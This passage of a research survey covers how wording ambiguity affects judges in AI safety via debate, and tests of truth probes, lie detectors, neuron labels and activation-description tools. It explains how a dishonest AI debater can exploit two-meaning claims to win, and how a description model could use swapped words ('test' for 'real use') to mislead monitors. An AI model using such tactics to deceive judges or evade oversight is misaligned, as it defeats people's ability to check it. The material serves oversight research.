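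Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that models labelled offensive by 2.7 points. A developer who used these models to decide how to lay out the questions would have predicted the wrong direction for people. Saving effort would explain the difference if people ticked only one box for that reason, since this doesn't apply to models. But the tasks given to people and models also differed in other ways, which may account for part of the contrast.

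Showing the models tweets in groups of six raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. The designs without confidence scores are the fairest comparison with the human task, and they changed the models' results more than the five layouts had changed people's. The seven models included GPT-5.4 but no Claude or Gemini model, and newer models might behave differently.

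Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions the same throughout, so their results don't show how much paraphrasing them would change the models' labels. They treat sensitivity to wording as another source of variation. A developer who wants to use a model as a test reader would have to check whether the same changes in wording affect both its answers and people's.

A model that reads a draft question correctly may share the assumptions of the model that wrote it. If both take "clear these out" to mean permanent deletion, the test won't reveal the ambiguity. It may be more useful to ask a model for several ways a person could misread the question, then test those readings on people. A model could easily suggest that the phrase means moving items to the recycle bin, but the developer would still need real users to find out how many read it that way.

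## Debate trials and the ambiguity of what judges are asked

In the vacation example, the debate judge decided only whether a passport would arrive in time. Her verdict on this small question can stand in for an answer to the larger one only if she understands its words as they were used in the larger argument.

### From a large question to a small one

A complete argument can be written out as a tree, with the answer at the top resting on a few claims, which rest on further claims, down to statements that a layperson can check. The full tree may be far too big to read, so a debate follows a single path down it. At each level one debater attacks a claim and the other defends it, and the judge rules on the last claim they reach. An honest debater who knows where the flaw lies can steer towards it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares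 this with Go, where one game follows only one sequence of moves but still shows which player is stronger.

The judge saves time by reading only the last claim in the tree, but may need the rest of the tree to know what the words in that claim mean.

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle from the book *Thinking Physics* and another defended a wrong answer by any means. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target that high because they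 wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small improvement over unaided guessing.

At first the debaters wrote freely, and the debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When an honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the iceberg's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then asked his own question.

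The researchers responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A disputed objection can become the whole subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

### A claim with two meanings

These rules made evasion harder but gave dishonest debaters a new opportunity to exploit ambiguity, because 250 characters is rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. Suppose a debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. She words X so that it has two reasonable meanings. In the first sense X is true but does not imply Y, and in the second it implies Y but is false. If her opponent disputes X, she says she meant the first sense, and if he disputes the step from X to Y, she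 says she meant the second.

One of the physics debates concerned an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. An example with invented numbers shows the error. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so an iceberg containing 900 kg of ice displaces 900 litres. Suppose the bubble holds 200 litres, all below the waterline, and fills with water when the air escapes.

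| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 200 litres | 0 |
| Total displacement | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub does not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase, although an increase would make the tub overflow. The debater can choose whichever meaning her opponent has not attacked. Barnes and colleagues list further ambiguities in the same phrase, such as whether it also covers the air the iceberg displaces.

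The honest debater can try to explain the trick, but must do so within the same character limit and to a judge who already finds the physics confusing. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining it did not work reliably. The judge also can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because the honest debater can't define every term either.

The vague wording in the file example was an accident, but here it helps a debater, and a system rewarded in training for winning debates would have a reason to look for such wording. The judge may also feel no doubt, since each claim sounds right on its own.

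### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

In a debate between AIs, unlike in a courtroom, the software can save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote its reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination.

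In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinking. He can ask several fresh copies the same question, and if their answers conflict, he can show the judge the contradiction.

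Barnes and colleagues also give an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, she says that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). She then has to account for the five, for example as three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice and her total is wrong. If it excludes 5, there is only one. In the example, a copy of the debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The judge can then settle the debate by looking for primes among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

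One question is enough here, but some concepts would take more text to define than the judge could read. Barnes and colleagues use the example of a very long computation. The dishonest debater gives a false final result and vaguely describes the computer's memory at the halfway point. The description has one reading that follows from the start of the computation and another that leads to the claimed result. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask about one small piece of the memory at a time. If the opponent's copies answer consistently, it is as if the opponent had written down the entire memory in advance, and the honest debater can work out which half contains the error. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing ability, cross-examination extends the problems a time-limited judge can settle from PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to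 NEXP, which includes problems with solutions too long for the judge to read.

The evidence from practice is much thinner. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of verdicts with and without it. Because human debaters can't be copied, the researchers proposed substitutes, including one in which a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers for the person who made it. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that later human trials have not used cross-examination and asks whether anyone can replicate its benefit.

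It could also fail if a copy refuses to commit itself, for instance by objecting to how the question is framed. The honest debater can quote the refusal, but the judge has to recognise it as evasion. Training might also never stabilise. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but surprise the opponent, which is a copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate.

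A more serious problem remains even when every word is clear. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe arguments so long that neither debater can find the flaw. Their simplest example concerns a huge number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater picks a suitable dividing point and claims that the number has no prime factor below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which, so asking what the claims mean won't help him.

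Buhl and colleagues base their plan on prover-estimator debate, a newer format that its designers hope will avoid such arguments. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debater can define the same term differently in different parts, and a judge who sees only the last claim may not notice. Cross-examination prevents this, and they hope a future format will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

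### Which answer is better?

Asking the judge whether a claim is true also causes problems. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so the claim isn't true, but calling it false might suggest that France has a king with hair. They therefore asked judges which of two answers was better. Under the rules of the 2019 trials, this meant deciding whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with or without the opponent's objection attached.

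The new question is practical because it always has an answer, but the verdict means something different. A judge can truthfully say that one answer is better when both are bad. She also has to weigh accuracy against helpfulness, and the instruction does not tell her how. She might prefer a rough answer because she finds it more useful than an exact but unwieldy one, and a system that takes her verdict as evidence of truth would then learn the wrong thing.

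The word "better" can mislead even a careful judge when debaters give probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Such claims turn out to be true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest answer looks better. If the reward depends only on how often a debater wins, exaggerating earns more reward. Barnes and Christiano fix this by scoring debaters on the probabilities they gave. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses about 2 points to the dishonest one over the 98 true cases but gains about 10.6 points on them over the two false ones.

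Judges in the 2019 trials also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anyone they caught lying or misleading should lose, and they could accept whatever both sides agreed on. This is easier than weighing two long arguments, but it turns the judge's task into finding the liar. An honest debater who makes a careless mistake might then lose despite having the right answer. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not matter if perfect honesty is the best strategy, though they worry that such a judge might not reward a system for becoming slightly less dishonest.

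The puzzles could be ambiguous too. While preparing dishonest arguments, the researchers sometimes found that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable because the puzzle left something out. They later added a "question-definer", a person who told debaters what the puzzle meant without seeing the debate or the official answer. This resembles the definitions that survey interviewers read out, and it depends on having someone who can say what the asker meant. When a user asks an AI system a vague question, the user may be the only person who can explain what it means.

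### A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions

Even with good rules, judges will misread some questions, and nobody will know in advance which ones. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way to make debate tolerate these errors. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

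If the judge misreads some questions in Alice's favour, Bob can mark those and correct them. He can also overturn right answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of that many errors. To stop Bob from choosing his exceptions during the debate, the software saves a copy of him, called Cliff, once the main question is known but before the debate begins. It asks Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time, and tests him on a sample to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. Irving notes that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance.

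The difficulty is what "all questions" means. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge after training has taught debaters how to win. Suppose a judge misreads 1% of ordinary questions, all containing a word like "displacement" that changes meaning with context. Debaters who learn that such words win debates may steer towards them until they appear in 60% of the final questions. The judge's error rate then rises from 1% to 60%, although she reads no worse than before. In the mixture formula from the discussion of learners, d is no longer a fixed property of the audience, because the debaters' choices affect it.

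Either way of setting Bob's limit then has a drawback. If he may overrule 1% of the questions that debaters actually ask, he can't correct most of the judge's mistakes. Letting him overrule 1% of ordinary questions would allow him to correct them all, but also to reject any argument that depends on an ambiguous word, including honest ones. Alice would then have to find another route to her conclusion, which might not exist.

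Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in comments on the proposal. He asked how an experiment could check ε when many of the questions we would want judges to answer have no known right answers. He also compared the judge to an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overrule the oracle on every program relevant to it, because these make up a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Alice might then be unable to win even when she is right.

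One suggestion in the reply to the first objection was to compare ordinary judges' answers with those of larger teams with more time and expertise, who could sometimes give better answers. This would give some idea of ε, provided the distribution of questions is known. The other suggestion was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. According to the reply, this second method is not ideal. It finds the largest error rate that the system can guard against while still making useful progress, and the judges' actual rate may be higher.

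Misreadings may be easier to measure than other errors, because checking for them doesn't require knowing the right answer. A researcher who doesn't know whether the water spills can still repeat the question with "the iceberg" defined, as in the smoking interviews, and count how many verdicts change. The sample would have to come from trained debates, since ordinary questions would contain too few of the ambiguous words. This would still measure only one source of error. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics but warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their plan.

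### What human judges answered

The best count of misread questions comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read, while the debaters could read the stories and quote short passages. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 "consultancies", in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The paper classifies the causes of the wrong verdicts, and a verdict could have several.

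| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question itself was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| The answer depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to about 24 wrong debates, so the first row is roughly four debates and one consultancy. Four out of 154 is under 3%. The true rate of misreading was probably higher, because the researchers looked for causes only when the verdict was wrong, and a judge who misreads the question will often still pick the right one of two answers by luck. The numbers are too small to show that debate makes people misread questions more often.

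The researchers told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so the debaters argued about what the writer had in mind, including any mistakes the writer might have made. In about 10% of debates, debaters who had read the story rated the official answer as completely ambiguous, and in another 3% they thought it was probably or definitely wrong. A judge who found the better answer could therefore be marked wrong. The instruction suits an experiment that needs a fixed standard, but real users want an answer to their own question. The researchers warn that a debater might persuade a user to adopt a reading of her question that works against her interests.

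*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a later experiment that used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 cases. Inattentiveness played a part in 25% of the debates they judged wrongly, but that category includes both misreading the debate and overlooking important evidence, so the figure doesn't show how many judges misunderstood what they had to decide.

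Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked human judges whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but barely changed with consultancy (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The choice of judges may have contributed to debate's better result, because the consultancies came first and the researchers then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

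Rahman and colleagues had screened out vague claims, but the meanings of claims still shifted in their transcripts. One claim was that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The debater defending it mentioned evidence that antibodies can last for decades. The other debater replied that not everyone develops long-lasting antibodies, as if this counted against the claim, and the judge began asking about long-lasting antibodies too. The first debater then pointed out that the claim was only about making antibodies, and the judge ended up siding with that debater. An opponent who objects when the question changes can thus keep the judge on the right question, whereas a single adviser has no reason to object.

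Correction is harder when the original claim is ambiguous. In another debate, an AI judge playing a sceptical person decided that children have "a significantly high risk" of complications from the virus, a claim the dataset labels false. One debater had described serious risks to children with other illnesses, and the other had said that only 1.5% of children with the disease needed hospital care. Both debaters could be right, because the claim doesn't specify which children it covers or how high the risk must be.

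Some judges may understand a question but answer it by deciding whether they trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them consult an AI model they knew was right most of the time. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, and people who had consulted it were right on 71%. When the model's first answer was wrong, people reached the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in four the person seemed to have selected the opposite of what they intended.

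Someone who wants the answer can sensibly defer to a source that is usually right, but a developer who asks for a verdict to check the model learns nothing from a judge who repeats what the model said. Showing people arguments for both sides seemed to help when the model was wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after about 20 minutes of online research, even when the answers were wrong. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit these conclusions to the simple methods they tested, which did not include a full debate.

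### AI judges and the critic's word

Developers often use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the fall.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied what AI judges do with criticism in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which they summarised in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In a debate, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed. In a consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's defence. The researchers then read the judges' reasoning on correct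 verdicts to see whether the judges had checked anything themselves. The gains below are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
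| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the last two pairs, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges summarised the critique as testimony when they should have verified it as a claim. On this account, the judges reported what the participants said about the program when their task was to decide whether it worked.

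In a successful case, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted impossible totals, such as 3 for a tree with three nodes, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this example and changed its verdict. In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the code treated zero as a special case.

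The failed judge had drawn up a table of checks, including one for zero, so it may have understood that it was supposed to verify the code but done it badly. Elasky and colleagues also found that the weakest judges made more reasoning errors, and that in both unsuccessful pairs the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations. Researchers could test them further by telling the judge to run the critic's example through the code before giving a verdict. If that restored the benefit of debate, the original instruction was probably at fault. If the judge still invented results, it more likely lacked the ability.

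The original prompt encouraged judges to be sceptical, which made them reject many correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain from debate for the larger Qwen pair shrank but remained statistically significant, so part of the apparent benefit had come from the original wording making judges do worse without debate.

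## Tests of probes and of verbal descriptions of a model's internal states

A debate judge relies on what the debaters say. Probes read a model's internal activations, so in principle they could detect a lie that persuades the judge. But people still have to put the question into words. They build a probe by labeling examples under one question, such as "Is this statement false?", and whoever uses the probe may take its output as the answer to another, such as "Is the model lying?" Other tools describe an internal state in words, and a person then judges the description without seeing the state.

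### How a truth probe works

In the small model Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's activation is a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or part of a word. To train a linear probe for truth, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, record the activation at the final full stop of each labelled statement, when the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtract the average activation, then search for the weights that make this formula fit the labels best:

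P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)))

The h's are the numbers in the activation, and the w's are the weights. Researchers call the weights, taken together, a truth direction. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted sum would be 1.3 and the probability 79%.

Only the labels in this procedure concern truth, so the probe may pick up any property that matches them. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists several properties that would do about as well as truth on simple facts, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X".

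### Looking for truth without labels

People can't label statements when they don't know the answers themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the need for labels by using logic. They completed each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. Training minimised this quantity:

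[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both versions 50%. On average, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers showed one model a series of wrong answers before each question, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%.

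However, properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any division of the questions into two groups can satisfy it perfectly. They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. A probe can then make both parts of the formula zero, regardless of what is in the reviews, by giving "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" 0 after "Banana", and the reverse after "Shed". In practice, many of the trained probes did separate the prompts by these words, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%.

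In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. This is less surprising given that the prompt also told the model that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made her opinion a good guide to the next word. But in a subtler test that described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it mattered.

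Levinstein and Herrmann found that training probes on labelled statements did not solve the problem either. Their probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts and falsehoods correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe could do worse than chance on negated statements if it had learned to detect whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, since they do with or without the negation. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training examples raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. The method without labels scored 50% to 57% on pairs of sentences and their negations, mostly because its probes had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

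### Newer tests of rewording

Newer models and a better choice of layer can fix the simplest failures with negation. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. Probes from layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B scored near 0, but probes from the middle layers did well. This result doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers of an older model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

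When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction that probes learned for simple facts became almost unrelated to the original one in many layers. Other instructions to assess the statement gave directions similar to the new one, so the exact wording mattered less. Truth directions also depended on the task. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82.

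A probe can also fail on ordinary paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained on wrong answers and found an "honesty" direction that scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions. Rewording the questions by replacing some words, restructuring sentences, or translating into another language and back reduced the score to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five types of model. With 106 questions at each level of paraphrase, scores this low are hard to distinguish from guessing.

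Such a drop might come from the probe, or the model's internal representations might separate true from false statements less clearly when the wording is unusual. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, both trained and tested new probes on the altered text. They used typos, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but scores fell as the text became less predictable to the model. This points to the model's representations, although heavy typos or bad machine translation may also have destroyed some of the meaning.

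### From false statements to lies

A probe that recognises falsehood reliably could still be a poor lie detector. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Mr Bronston, whom an examiner asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. Such answers mislead because listeners assume, as Grice described, that an answer gives all the relevant information.

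Berger wrote an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. Truth probes for three models flagged 79% to 84% of the false answers, 47% to 57% of the misleading ones and 18% to 28% of the honest ones. When Berger trained and tested the probes on dialogues in which each answer followed its question, they flagged 64% to 82% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones than before. Perhaps an irrelevant reply looks more like a wrong answer when the question comes before it. But Berger put the answers into the models' input without telling the models to deceive anyone, so the experiment tested how the probes respond to misleading text. A model's activations may be different when it is trying to mislead someone.

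Researchers can get a model to lie by telling it to, but the instruction then becomes part of the example. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography scored a perfect 1.0 on lies about science and history. All the lies came from prompts that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

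von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this kind of mistake with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, false answers followed an instruction to play the character, and true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the instruction to play the character, so the instruction no longer gave the answer away. In the third, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but only the wrong answer was in square brackets. A probe that had confused truth with obedience would get this test backwards. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

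| Examples used to train the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Right answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive reply | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
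| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row to avoid confusing truth with obedience, so its perfect score in the third test is no surprise. Its score with the same instruction is more impressive, because its training included no such characters. But other confusions probably remain. On the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same instruction.

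These scores depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, because a false answer can harm users whatever the reason for it. Smith and colleagues use a definition of strategic deception that excludes a model playing a flat-earther on request. A probe that does not flag the flat-earther's false answers would be wrong by the first definition but could be right by the second. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a lie if someone has told the model to deceive and the model otherwise gets the answer right.

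That rule leaves out models that lie without instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to lie. Cooney first checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that their beliefs contradicted their answers. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Another AI model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the checks gave it an advantage by favouring lies that show up in the reasoning.

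Choosing a narrower question may help. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. But tests on artificial data suggest that a developer who knows which type of deception to look for could get some of this improvement by choosing a probe in advance.

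### Labels for neurons and features

Researchers using a probe start with a human concept and look for it in the model. Automatic labelling reverses this by starting with part of the model and looking for a concept to describe it. The part may be a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few patterns from a large collection. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards the autoencoder only for accurate rebuilding, whether or not anyone can understand the patterns. A person or language model therefore has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common.

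In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to ten passages, five that had produced its strongest responses and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to only 64% of new sentences that matched their labels, and only half of the text that activated them matched the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". The researchers also found no good evidence that the neurons influenced the model's behaviour in the way the labels implied.

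A bad label can get a high score. Suppose, for example, that a feature responds to 1,000 of 100,000 passages. A language model labels it "lying" because its strongest responses are all to stories about lying, but most of its weaker responses are to ordinary dialogue in novels.

| | Feature responds | Feature does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is about lying | 200 | 100 |
| Passage is not about lying | 800 | 98,900 |

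The label accounts for only 200 of the 1,000 responses. But it fits the five strongest, and it is wrong about only 900 of the 100,000 passages, so five random passages will include none of its errors about 96% of the time. If a developer used the feature as an alarm, four out of five alerts would have nothing to do with lying. Even the fifth might come from a model honestly summarising a story about a liar.

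Scoring a label on the feature's weaker responses, and on passages chosen to match the label, would expose these errors but would not show whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes as the label implies.

### Asking questions about an activation

Newer tools produce sentences instead of short labels. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using cases where the text behind the activations shows the right answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to more kinds of training question. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, given extra training. Researchers insert activations at reserved places in a prompt that also contains a question, and the oracle writes an answer. Its training questions include what the original model's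 hidden instructions were and which words came just before or after the activation.

An oracle's answer can depend on the question's wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour the last option, the researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. This cancels the effect of order but not other effects of wording, such as the effect of assuming that the model must believe one or the other.

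A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found anything new in the activations. It may have inferred what text the original model was reading and answered from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that, for some of the tasks used to test these tools, a language model can do as well from the text alone. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles make things up and give vague answers. Their changes to training made oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

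A negative answer is also hard to interpret. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, the activation may not contain that concept, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words, a distinction made in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). How confident the oracle sounds doesn't help much, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that it can be almost unrelated to whether the answer is right.

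### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that needs no set question. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely matching the original activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, compared with none for always guessing the average.

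The method has helped find problems in models. According to Šekrst and Geld, descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. Researchers then found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the descriptions.

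But accurate rebuilding does not show that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with an argument about swapped words. Suppose the first copy always wrote "test" when it should have written "real use", and the reverse, and the second copy swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activation would be just as accurate, but anyone reading the description would be wrong every time. Developers discourage such private codes by first training both copies on ordinary English summaries and then penalising the first copy for departing from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them accurate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that false claims about the original text did not become rarer with more training.

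Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to pick out the true account of a conversation from similar accounts that were false in one or two details. A score of 0 means the reader did no better than with a description of a different conversation, and 100% means it always ranked the true account first. An AI judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it read the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. Answers from an activation oracle gave a score of 19%, but Denamganaï asked the oracle only one general question, and it might have done better with a specific one.

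A reader can learn what was said by reading the conversation, so verbal descriptions of a model's internal states would be more useful for facts that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

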